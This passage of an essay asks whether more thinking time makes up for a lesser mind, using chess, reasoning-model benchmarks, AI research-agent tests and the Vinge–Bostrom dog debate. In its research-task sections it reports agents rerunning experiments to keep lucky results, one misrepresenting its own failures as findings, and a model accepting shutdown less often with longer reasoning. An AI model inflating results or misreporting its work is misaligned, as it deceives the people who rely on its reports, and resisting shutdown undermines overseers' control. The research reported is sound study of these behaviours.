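A standard shortcut, which skips lines of play that can't affect the choice, can at best double this to about eight. Hutter thinks the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player. Improvement at chess therefore has a limit, but the limit is so high that a machine could keep improving for as long as anyone chose to run it.

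It is harder to establish whether longer thinking reaches a ceiling in ordinary life. Hutter uses a measure that scores every agent from zero to one by how well it would do on average across all possible problems. The top score belongs to a theoretical agent that no computer could run, so real machines can only get closer to it. Hutter doubts that humans are already near the top, but he can't rule it out, and if they are, extra thinking of any kind would add little. He adds that in a contest between two agents near the ceiling, a tiny advantage could still decide the winner.

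### What a doubling buys

An anytime algorithm is a program that can stop at any moment with an answer, which tends to improve the longer the program runs. For example, a program might plan a van's route through fifty stops by starting with a random order, then repeatedly reversing a stretch of the route and keeping the change if the total distance falls. A random route is bad in many ways, so the program finds many improvements in the first second. Later, most changes make the route longer. Eventually no single change helps, even though a very different route might be shorter. More running time is then useless unless someone gives the program another way to search.

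According to Hutter, some anytime algorithms reach the perfect answer with unlimited computing power, usually in well-defined search and planning problems. In more realistic situations, which usually involve learning, they stop improving before they reach it. One reason is that the evidence is limited. After seeing 100 tosses of a bent coin, a person can estimate its chance of heads to within about five percentage points, but thinking about the same tosses for a thousand years won't narrow that range.

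The change is less abrupt in chess programs, which keep improving as they think longer, though each improvement takes more time than the last. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player rated 50 points above an opponent can expect to score about 57% against them. In the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil puts the best programs on ordinary computers in 1997 at 2,400 to 2,500 points and says they would have needed "orders of magnitude more time" to match the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who was at about 2,800.

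If "orders of magnitude" means 100 to 1,000 times as long, the programs needed seven to ten doublings of thinking time to gain 300 to 400 points. Each doubling then added roughly 30 to 60 points.

If each doubling of thinking time kept adding the same few dozen points, which is a generous assumption for a game with a limit on how well it can be played, a program that started at one minute per move and doubled its time twenty times would end up taking about two years per move. The last doubling would add a whole year per move, but it would improve the program only as much as the first doubling, which added one minute. At this rate, a thousand years of thought is only about ten doublings better than one year.

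People also gain from extra time. Chess grandmasters make more mistakes, and worse mistakes, in rapid games than in slow games. The gain from doubling their thinking time is harder to measure, because ratings compare players with one another, and both players in a rapid game are short of time.

### Reasoning length in language models

Language models make a better test than either, since a researcher can tell the same model to think more or less and change nothing else. Researchers call this extra effort test-time compute because the model uses it while answering, not during training. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to use it. A system can produce many answers in parallel, search through a tree of partial solutions, correct itself over several turns, or write one long chain of reasoning, which is the closest of these to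 a long period of reflection.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. People typically took about a minute per question. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a model passes a family only if it answers all four correctly on each of four attempts. This standard is so strict that a model with 97% accuracy and randomly scattered errors would pass only 61% of the families.

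Raising the effort setting helped a great deal on some kinds of question and hardly at all on others.

| Model and questions | Families passed, low effort | Families passed, highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, all questions | 63.1% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, mathematics and rule-following | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, all questions | 35.3% | 67.6% |

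The gain on vision is between one and two families out of 51, which could easily be chance. Perceptual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points, made up 73% of all wrong answers. A likely explanation is that written reasoning works on what the model has already extracted from the picture, so it can't recover a detail the model missed. The models had no tools in this test, so they couldn't crop or enlarge the image as a person might lean in to look again.

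Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 8.0% of the families with no reasoning and 44.7% at high effort. Low effort was enough for 78% of that improvement. Some models were barely affected by the setting. GPT-6 Astra lost only 2.5 points at low effort, though its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, lost at least 18.

Longer thinking made the models more reliable but didn't enable them to solve new questions. At both low and high effort, they almost always got at least one of the sixteen answers in a family right. The questions were therefore too easy to test whether longer thinking can extend what a model is able to solve.

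### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Longer thinking can also make answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to find out when this happens. In the simplest, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, followed by one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and then has to answer how many fruits you have. The correct answer to all 2,500 questions was two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of them right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. When the irrelevant material was computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80%.

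DeepSeek R1 did much worse in one version of the experiment. Gema and colleagues let the model decide how long to think, collected five answers to each question, and ranked them by length. With five distractions in the prompt, accuracy dropped from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest.

That result may arise because attempts that go wrong early run longer, in which case the length is a symptom of the error, not its cause. The experiment in which researchers set the thinking budget themselves is a better test of whether length causes errors. R1's performance did not decline in that experiment, but Opus 4's declined in both experiments.

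In their written reasoning, the models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractions and tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. In their longest attempts at logic puzzles, they kept testing new hypotheses and second-guessing sound deductions. Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were by far the best predictor, but as Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress. Showing it a few examples of students with their actual grades largely corrected this.

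A related problem appeared when Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that looked like famous paradoxes. The models recognised the paradox and applied its complicated solution. Models from late 2026 still make this mistake. Kelly and colleagues found that in 8% of wrong answers, a model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise without noticing the changed detail.

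These declines don't always occur. The models that Gema and colleagues tested kept their accuracy on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned, and OpenAI's o3 improved with longer budgets on the questions containing code. Training also makes a large difference. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), which examines models that answer questions about sound recordings, an untrained model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning lengthened. After training that rewarded good reasoning and penalised needless length, accuracy peaked at 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, which is a sentence or two.

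A long argument also gives errors more opportunities. If each step has one chance in a thousand of being wrong and nobody checks, a thousand-step argument is sound 37% of the time:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

At ten thousand steps, the chance is about one in 22,000. A checker that catches each bad step as it occurs removes the problem, and mathematics has programs that do this by verifying proofs line by line. It is therefore unsurprising that some of the most impressive machine results are in mathematics. Kelly and colleagues mention a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in the same paper where they report models miscounting objects.

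All of these experiments cover a tiny part of the range relevant to the comparison. The largest reasoning budget that Gema and colleagues used was about 16,000 tokens, which would take a fast typist a little under two hours to type. Nobody has measured how much a model's results improve between its first subjective year of thinking and its thousandth.

### Longer tasks

Research projects are a closer comparison to long human reflection. In 2024 the evaluation group METR introduced RE-Bench, a set of seven realistic machine-learning research problems. The *AI R&D Evaluation Report* compares AI agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 attempts under the same conditions. When each side had two hours in total per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours the experts scored about twice as high as the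 agents. The experts started slowly but kept improving after the agents, which had been quick to try things, stalled.

Nobody worked for 32 hours straight, though. The results for longer time budgets came from taking the best of several separate attempts, so part of the apparent human advantage on long projects comes from using several people. According to *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast about the results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 ranked between the 10th and 40th percentile of the experts over eight hours. Taking the best of several independent runs also improved the agents' ranking significantly, but not to the level of the top experts.

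Those models are now two years old, and their successors can work for much longer. Bespoke Labs has a benchmark of 29 machine-learning research tasks on which agents work for 24 hours. The models' ranking changes with the time allowed, so the agent that leads early isn't always the one that makes the best use of a day. The benchmark scores agents on both a visible test and a hidden one, since an agent with a whole day may only be learning to fit the visible test. A better model can also reduce the time needed. In a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people working with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6.

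AI models are still weak at long, open-ended work. The research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. The target was the improvement that human researchers had reported in a paper neither model had seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Sol achieved at most 15% of that improvement after a correction for how slowly its method ran, and that Fable 5 achieved none.

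How the models used their remaining time is more telling than their scores. When they stopped making progress, both reran nearly identical experiments and kept the luckiest results. If twenty runs of a useless method differ only by chance, the best will typically land almost two standard deviations above the average, which can look like a discovery. The models noted in their own records that this would inflate their scores. Extra time gave them more chances to mistake luck for progress, or to mislead the people reading the results.

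Epoch AI has also tested models on its staff's everyday work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the leading models in October met 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet, and did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was studying, and further analysis of those results would only have built on that mistake.

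*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on the next round of tests, in November, which included these two newer models. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks they reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. If a model keeps its first attempt, a longer deadline doesn't improve the result, however fast the model runs. This is a failing of habit and judgement, and later training may well correct it, as it corrected the audio models' tendency to ramble.

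### A thousand years in a row

Even if a machine doesn't have this failing and thinks as well as a capable person who never gives up, its thousandth year of thinking could be worth much less than its first. Vinge expected this. He predicted burn-out and compared a mind of fixed capacity to "a repeating tape loop", but he gave no argument for either claim.

Any computer that receives no input and makes no random choices must eventually repeat itself, because its memory can be in only so many states, and once a state recurs, everything after it recurs too. But the number of states doubles with each bit of memory, and 300 bits already have more states than the observable universe has atoms. No sizable machine would run long enough to reach the repeat. If Vinge's tape loop is a real danger, it must come from habit, as the mind keeps approaching its problems in the same few ways.

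Language models have had a similar problem. An engineer commenting on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* saw no value in speeding up the models of 2024, because they would go badly wrong within a few minutes or get stuck in a loop without detecting it. Agents have since improved enough to work through 24-hour research tasks, but a day is a short test of whether a mind stops making progress.

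If a machine's thinking gets worse after a long run, its operators can restore a state they saved earlier, which no one can do for a person. The decline therefore needn't be permanent. But restoring the saved state, by itself, also erases what the machine has learned since, so a thousand years of thinking that restarted every year would contain no train of thought longer than one year.

Fresh starts help when a mind is inconsistent. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered 68.7% of the questions correctly on a single try, and 83.6% at least once in four tries. Fresh starts help much less when a mind makes the same errors every time. GPT-6.2 Astra went only from 97.8% to 97.9%, because when it got a question wrong, it nearly always got it wrong on all four tries.

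The machine has to keep notes to carry anything from one start to the next. A thinker who wrote one word a second through a thousand working years would leave 7.2 billion words, and reading them back at 300 words a minute would take another 200 working years. The notes are useful only if the machine can pick out what matters, and Hong found that models lack this skill. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a related test in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. As of July, Epoch AI saw little evidence that the models learned from their earlier games.

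Retraining is the most powerful remedy, because it changes the mind itself. Vinge believed that a mind would have to grow to live indefinitely, and he wondered what sympathy the later mind could have for its earlier self. Even a little extra thinking can change the attitudes a model expresses. When Gema and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether it minded being switched off, the share of answers in which it accepted this fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning got longer. OpenAI's o3 moved slightly the other way, and Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its preference was real, so this is weak evidence about lasting changes of attitude.

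Retraining also takes the machine outside premise 2, which is about an unchanged mind. If the retrained version is better, the improvement comes from its new abilities as well as the time. Retraining also does not guarantee improvement. The human method that Fable 5 and Sol failed to match was a way for a model to teach itself from its own mistakes.

The thousand years of history that the comparison brings to mind involved many people with different educations and interests, and new generations with no stake in defending the old ideas. They also kept gathering new evidence, often with instruments their predecessors lacked.

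Other minds are especially valuable for finding mistakes. If five readers each have an independent 30% chance of missing a certain error, all five will miss it only about once in 400 times. One person who rereads the argument five times does much worse, because whatever hid the error the first time is likely to hide it again. Copies of a machine are also likely to miss the same errors. Even models from rival companies share blind spots. In one test by Kelly and colleagues, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant of a spatial question, though the models had little trouble with the other three variants.

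Copies don't have to stay identical, though. Hutter expects that software minds will be about as cheap to copy and modify as other software, and will therefore become much more varied. A machine could train its copies on different material, have them criticise one another, and replace those that had stopped producing ideas. If the copies could also gather new evidence, their work would be much more like the history of a civilisation than one person's reflection, and describing a day of it as a thousand years of one person's thought would leave out most of what happened.

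## Whether enough time can make up for a lesser mind

Under Premise 3, a better mind gets to the same results sooner, so some number of human years always makes up the difference. This rules out a mind that keeps making progress for a thousand years and still never reaches what a better mind finds in an afternoon. In 1993 Vinge challenged the idea that more time is always enough by asking about a dog whose mind runs far faster than normal: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

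### The fast-thinking dog

Vinge left the argument as a question, but the steps are easy to fill in:

1. At normal speed, a dog never has certain insights that humans have.
2. Running a mind faster changes when it has its thoughts, but not which thoughts it can have.
3. So a sped-up dog never has those insights, however many subjective years it lives through.
4. A superintelligence could stand to a human roughly as a human stands to a dog.
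5. So a sped-up human might never have the insights of such a superintelligence.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh responded to people who expect ever-faster chips to set off runaway growth in machine intelligence. He wrote that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He added that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not replace. Walsh expected machines to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that their intelligence would then grow exponentially.

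Vinge used the example of a sped-up dog to argue that a superintelligence would be more than a fast human, and Walsh used it to argue that speed won't produce a superintelligence. Both can be right. Vinge's argument implies that "a thousand years in a day" understates the abilities of a machine that is better than us in kind, while Walsh's implies that the phrase overstates those of a machine that is fast but otherwise no match for a person.

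In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy points out that most intelligence tests have time limits, so a faster mind would score higher. Speed raises the score only up to a point. Given a million hours for a one-hour test, a person would answer every question they could and correct all their careless slips. After that the score would stop rising, because thinking faster doesn't help with a question they couldn't answer even with unlimited time.

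Yampolskiy also disputes step 2. He argues that a dog that lived for a thousand years would change as it learned. With thousands of years of training, he thinks, it might play decent chess, since its brain is a neural network much like ours. One objection is that dogs lack the brain structures behind language, which would take millions of years to evolve. He replies that some people who are missing most of their brain have nearly normal abilities, so he suspects that these structures are less specialised than they seem. He says the argument is only speculation until someone can run the experiment on an accurately simulated dog.

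Training isn't the same as living for a long time, though. The trainer in Yampolskiy's example already knows chess, chooses the exercises and rewards the right moves, so the insight comes from a human. Vinge was asking whether the dog would reach such an insight by itself. Yampolskiy's other example has the same problem. An Intel 286 chip is too slow to recognise live speech. It could do so if it ran faster, but only with a speech-recognition program that people had already written.

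Step 4 is the weakest part of Vinge's argument, because it rests on an analogy with a mind that doesn't exist yet. Humans may have crossed some threshold that dogs haven't. In 1998 Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against the view that a human-level mind could understand higher ones, though perhaps slowly. But premise 3 requires a person to make a discovery, and people can understand discoveries they could never have made.

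### Twenty poodles and a tape

In October 1997, while working on a paper about superintelligence, Nick Bostrom asked a mailing list whether a human brain or a dog's brain would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough. Bostrom (1997) argued in *Genius dogs* that both could.

Bostrom's argument relied on the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to a table of rules. A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape. Bostrom said that any person of normal intelligence can do by hand what a universal Turing machine does, given enough scrap paper, time and patience. On the standard view, known as Church's thesis, a universal Turing machine can carry out every mechanical procedure. If a superintelligence works mechanically, some program describes what it does, and a sped-up person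 could follow that program.

He then gave a recipe for doing the same with twenty poodles. Trainers spend a few months teaching the dogs the basic operations of a Turing machine, using coloured lights as the input and a push of the paw as the output. A computer then simulates the dogs' brains. The simulated dogs run back and forth along a virtual tape that carries their instructions, so they don't need to remember anything. Bored dogs make mistakes, but they don't all get bored at once, so the pack's output is whatever most of them choose. Any dog that disagrees with the majority gets a virtual electric shock. The program on the tape is either a "universal intelligence algorithm" or a simulation of a human genius.

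Hal Finney replied within the hour that the answer was uninteresting because it assumes that a superintelligent program already exists, and anyone who had one could run it much more efficiently on an ordinary computer. He thought the interesting question was how hard the program would be to write. He also said that the intelligence would not belong to the dogs. Yudkowsky made this objection more bluntly later that evening: "It isn't the human that's superintelligent, it's the program." He said it makes no difference whether a human, a dog or a computer performs the operations.

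Anders Sandberg, another member of the list, distinguished qualitative intelligence, the ability to come up with good solutions, from quantitative intelligence, the ability to solve many problems in a given time. He wrote that speeding up a mind increases only its quantitative intelligence, so an uploaded dog will remain a dog even if it lives for millennia.

The next day Bostrom agreed that only the whole system would be superintelligent, and called his original message "rather silly". But he now suggested that an ordinary person who knows some programming could program a superintelligence after less than a week of teaching, if they had an arbitrarily powerful computer with cameras and robot arms. The necessary algorithm might fit on the back of an envelope, and a clever person might discover it in a few months or even an afternoon. He supposed that nobody had found it yet because it would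 be too inefficient to be useful.

Finney had also asked whether a person sped up a million times would be superintelligent when relying on their "own native reasoning powers". Bostrom said yes, provided someone had first taught the person a universal intelligence algorithm. That condition changed the question, because the person would again be following someone else's program.

Bostrom thought the person could in principle find the program by trial and error, even by exhaustive search, but would need an automatic test for intelligence because checking every candidate by hand would take too long. An ordinary IQ test wouldn't work, because the search would turn up programs that could answer only the test's questions.

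Finney asked what program a person would write first if a genie gave them an infinitely fast computer with unlimited memory. He imagined letting simple programs compete and reproduce until something clever evolved. He thought the result would probably be a huge tangle that would take years to study, and that it might contain minds the programmer might be unable to recognise.

Bostrom's guess that the algorithm could be simple looks more plausible now than it did in 1997. One of the learning rules he mentioned, backpropagation, is short enough to write on an envelope, and engineers use it to train today's language models. Building those models also took decades of research, enormous computers and a large share of everything people have written.

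Finney recalled arguing in an earlier debate on the list that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, no matter how long or hard they thought. He had suggested testing this by giving an average person hard Mensa problems and unlimited time. This test would be fairer to premise 3 than a timed one, because speed would not affect the score.

### Following a program and thinking of one

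A mind that can follow every step of a solution may still be unable to come up with it. Given enough time, even a pack of poodles could follow the steps. Premise 3 requires a mind that can come up with the steps itself, because someone reflecting alone for a thousand years has no instructions to follow.

Yudkowsky compared Bostrom's mistake to one by the philosopher John Searle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, Searle imagined sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following a computer program, without knowing any Chinese. He wouldn't understand the conversation, so he concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. The most common reply is that he is only the processor in a larger system, and that the system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the whole system and still not know the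 Chinese word for hamburger.

Some of Searle's critics respond that his head would then contain two minds. In the philosopher David Cole's version, someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers wouldn't be Searle's, since his memories and beliefs play no part in producing them.

Premise 3 doesn't depend on which side of this dispute is right. Most of Searle's critics agree with him that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, and working faster wouldn't help him understand it. If he ran a program that discovered a new theory of gravity, he wouldn't have discovered it himself, and he might not even know the program was about gravity.

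Running a mind by hand would also be extremely slow. Erdil estimated the human brain at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a person can do, generously, one operation per second with pencil and paper, simulating one second of a genius's thought would take 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 32 million years. A person sped up a million times would still need 32 years of clock time to simulate that second.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett also disagreed with Searle, and his reasons give speed a larger role. In *Fast Thinking* (1987), he describes two machines that run the same program, one a million times slower and built from beer cans and string. Only the fast machine can guide a body through the real world. Dennett thinks we might reasonably call only that one a mind, because a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to react isn't intelligent in practice.

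He makes a similar argument about the flat creatures in the novel *Flatland*. Wires in a two-dimensional brain can't cross, so signals would have to take turns at the junctions, as cars do at traffic lights. Such a brain could in principle compute anything ours can, but the delays would make it too slow to control quick, intelligent behaviour like ours.

Dennett was even willing to bet that only an organic brain could be fast enough. He cited the same estimate of the brain's speed as Erdil, which was 100,000 times the speed of the parallel computers of the day. A single GPU can now match that speed, so his bet looks much worse than it did. He acknowledged, though, that the true requirement could be far higher.

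Dennett is right that speed can give a machine abilities that a slower copy lacks. But, as he points out, the slow machine would match the fast one if the world slowed down to suit it. An unsolved problem in number theory doesn't change while anyone thinks about it, so the fast machine would only finish earlier. Vinge's dog has a different program from a person, and slowing down the world wouldn't help it with number theory.

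### How far a faster search reaches

A mind that can't think of a solution can still search for one by trying every possibility. If each step offers b options, there are bᵈ sequences of d steps. A searcher that runs s times as fast can check s times as many sequences, which lets it look x steps further:

bᵈ⁺ˣ = s × bᵈ, so x = log_b(s)

A millionfold speed-up lets a chess search look 3.9 moves further ahead, as calculated earlier. In blind guessing, where each yes-or-no choice counts as one bit, the same speed-up gains about 20 bits.

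| Options at each step | Extra steps at 1,000 times the speed | At a million times | At a trillion times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (a yes-or-no guess) | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 35 (a chess move) | 1.9 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 250 (a move in Go) | 1.3 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

A millionfold speed-up lets someone try a million times as many guesses in the same time, a gain of about twenty bits. Four words of English text contain that much information by Zheng and Meister's measure. Someone trying to reconstruct a lost scientific paper by guessing likely sentences could therefore get only about four words further with the speed-up.

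Walsh makes a similar point about computers in general. He writes that even exponential improvements in performance are not enough to overcome problems whose difficulty grows faster. He also notes that such results usually concern the worst case, and that AI systems often solve practical problems with heuristics, which are rules of thumb for deciding what to try.

Good heuristics are a large part of what makes one mind better than another. Suppose that a plodding thinker has to consider ten options at each step of a problem, while a better one can see that only three are worth trying. The plodder runs a million times faster. The two take equally long when

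10ᵈ ÷ 1,000,000 = 3ᵈ, so d ≈ 11.5

The plodder finishes first on a problem eleven steps deep, but at twelve steps the better thinker wins despite the millionfold handicap. At twenty steps the better thinker is almost 29,000 times quicker, and at thirty almost five billion times. So no fixed number of the plodder's years equals a day of the better thinker's thought, because the number depends on the depth of the problem. Premise 3 fails here even though the plodder would eventually find every answer.

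The calculation assumes that the searcher gets no feedback until the last step. A lock with twenty dials, each numbered from zero to nine, has 10²⁰ combinations. If each dial clicks at the right number, a thief needs at most 200 tries. A proof gives this kind of feedback if someone can check each lemma separately. So does a theory that explains some of the data before it explains all of it. On problems like these, more time can make up for a large difference in ability.

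Bostrom's exhaustive search for an intelligent program had no such feedback along the way, which is why he needed a test for intelligence. Even where there is feedback, it may be too faint for some people to notice. An experienced mathematician can often tell that an approach is promising long before it produces a result, while a beginner trying the same approach sees no sign that it is.

### Problems that need steps in sequence

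Some problems can be solved with more time but not with more parallel processing. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many of the blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard one each blank depends on others, so the solver has to work through a long chain of deductions. Many easy puzzles may take as much work in total as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

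Complexity theory makes this exact by describing computations as circuits, which are layers of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is its number of layers, and its width is how many gates work side by side. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if circuits of reasonable width can solve it with a depth that grows only as some power of the logarithm of the problem's size. For an input of a million symbols, the logarithm is about 20, so the depth might be 20 or 400 layers. They call all other problems inherently serial. Most theorists believe that ordinary computers can solve some inherently serial problems in reasonable time, but no one has proved it.

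Rule 110 is a system that generates successive rows of black and white cells. Just eight rules determine each cell's colour from the colours of the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. Even so, theorists know of no general way to find the colour of a cell in the millionth row without working through the rows before it.

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers no matter how long the question is. Making the layers wider doesn't remove this limit unless the width grows exponentially, which soon becomes impossible. But a model that writes out its reasoning feeds each new token back in at the first layer, so every token can build on the ones before it.

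*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. In the paper's construction, each token records the output of one gate, and the transformer looks up earlier outputs when it needs them for later gates.

The number of reasoning tokens a model uses has to grow fast enough as questions get longer. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found that these tokens add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. On standard assumptions, such a model still can't always tell whether a network of one-way streets has a route from one point to another. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the question's length, the model can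 do much more on sequential problems.

Li and colleagues explain that a short chain helps so little because a parallel machine could try every possible chain at once and keep the one whose steps are consistent. If each token is a yes or a no, a chain of 20 tokens has about a million versions, so a million copies could each test one version without writing out the steps. A chain of 300 tokens would require more copies than anyone could ever run. Similarly, a millionfold speed-up lets a machine guess 20 more bits in the same time.

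Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks of this kind. One task was to track five items through a long series of shuffles. Without written steps, the model was right about 20% of the time, no better than chance, but with them it did well. Another task was to repeatedly square a number and take the remainder after dividing by a prime. A single-layer transformer learned to do this perfectly with written steps.

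Written steps also give a model more to learn from during training, which could have explained the improvement. To check, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same intermediate results without writing them down and reading them back. These models did worse on the serial tasks, especially when they had few layers.

These results are the best support for premise 3, since they show that a very simple network with enough time can do what a much larger one can't do at once. But they mostly concern following steps. In Li and colleagues' proof, the network's settings contain a description of the circuit, much as the poodles' tape contained their program. The proof shows that such settings exist, but not whether training would ever find them. In the experiments, the researchers worked out the steps themselves and trained the models to write them.

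A machine can also run for a long time without doing much serial work. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, start with random noise and remove it over many steps. Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, such a model can't solve problems that a fixed-depth network can't, even with unlimited steps. This fits earlier experiments they cite, in which image generation stopped improving at about 300 steps and a text model did about as well with 32 steps as with 1,024.

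These limits apply to problems in general, but most cases that come up in practice may have shortcuts, and an approximate answer that a parallel machine can find may be good enough. Liu and colleagues note that for problems so hard that the number of possibilities grows exponentially, the total amount of computation matters more than whether the steps come in sequence.

### Exchange rates between training and thinking

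Researchers have measured how much extra thinking time makes up for a worse mind, mostly in games and on test questions. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Each program combined a neural network, which judges a position without looking ahead, with a search through possible continuations. A program trained with ten times as much computing could play equally well using about one-fifteenth as much during play.

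If that rate always held, a program given a million times more thinking time could play as well with about 126,000 times less training. But Jones's boards were at most nine cells across, and his experiments covered far less than a millionfold difference in thinking time. Liu and colleagues reproduce later Hex data in which more search improved play at every level of training, and only programs that searched played perfectly.

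In chess, training can replace nearly all search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a network that picks its moves without looking ahead. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 against humans on the website Lichess. But these were blitz games, in which people also have little time to search, and its rating against other programs was only about 2,300.

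The network learned from about 15 billion judgements by Stockfish, a powerful chess program that does search. Each judgement took Stockfish a twentieth of a second:

15 billion × 0.05 seconds = 750 million seconds ≈ 24 years

The network's quick judgement therefore came partly from 24 years of thinking by another program, Stockfish. In a case like this, it makes some sense to measure in years how much better a mind is, but the number depends on the teacher. A weaker one would have needed more years or might never have been good enough.

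For language models, extra time can make up for smaller size within a limited range. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Model Parameters*, gave a small model extra time on mathematics questions. With the same total computation, it could beat a model 14 times its size on questions it already got right some of the time, but extra time helped very little on the hardest questions.

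How a model spends the time also matters. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on four mathematics benchmarks, in which one long chain of reasoning consistently beat a vote among several shorter ones that used the same number of tokens in total. On PhD-level science questions, the gains from voting levelled off, while longer reasoning kept helping until the model ran out of room. Depth had a similar advantage in a test with a simulated humanoid robot, where a network with twice as many layers outperformed one that was sixteen times as wide.

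Results from newer models are also mixed. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its highest effort did slightly better than the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon at low effort, but fell well behind when Carbon's effort was also raised. In METR's pilot study, people using the weaker of two assistants took almost twice as long to get the same results. But in Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method, even thousands of hours of GPU time didn't make up for Fable 5's shortcomings.

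In the studies that give a rate, the weaker system needed from less than twice to about fifteen times as much thinking to match the stronger one. These were all tasks it could already do at least some of the time. Even more thinking can make up for a larger gap in ability if the weaker system can recognise a right answer when it finds one. For example, a system that succeeds once in a thousand tries can make up for that by running a thousand times faster. But the plodder has a one in 10²⁰ chance of guessing all twenty steps of a problem, so it would almost certainly still fail with a million times as many tries.

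## Whether some thoughts are out of a lesser mind's reach

Vinge's argument about the fast-thinking dog assumes that a superintelligence could be to a person roughly what a person is to a dog. Bostrom explains quality superintelligence with the same kind of comparison. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 5*, such a mind can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, though it need not be better or faster at the work they can do. If some of its thoughts were permanently out of our reach, any estimate of its thinking in years of human reflection would be too low.

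### Four meanings of "cannot think it"

Someone who says that a chimpanzee cannot think about quantum theory might mean any of these:

- It cannot form the concepts. No experience or teaching would give it the idea of an electron.
- It cannot discover the theory unaided, although it might understand if someone explained it.
- It cannot hold the whole theory in mind at once, although it can understand each part.
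- It cannot finish the thought in the time available.

More time is a full solution only when a lesser mind's sole problem is that it can't finish in the time it has. Whether more time helps it make a discovery depends mostly on whether it gets feedback along the way. For example, a combination lock is much quicker to open if each dial clicks at the right number, because the dials can then be solved one at a time.

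When an idea is too large to hold in mind, more time helps only if the thinker can write things down. Multiplying two fifty-digit numbers takes 2,500 single-digit multiplications and many additions. Very few people can do this in their heads, but a patient child can do it on a large sheet of paper.

Writing down a thought that is too big to hold in mind often leaves a person with more work than they can finish. Suppose a theory has 10,000 parts, two of which contradict each other, and a reader can compare only two at a time. Checking all of the roughly 50 million pairs, at ten seconds each, would take 69 working years. If the contradiction appears only when the reader considers three parts together, there are about 167 billion combinations, which would take 231,000 working years to check. A thousand years of reflection would be enough for the pairs but far too short for the triples. A mind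 that could survey the whole theory at once might notice the contradiction immediately.

If a mind cannot form a concept, more time won't help unless the mind changes. Minds change as they learn, as Yampolskiy pointed out about the dog, so anyone who says a concept is out of a mind's reach has to claim that no course of learning would lead the mind to it.

### The case for permanent limits

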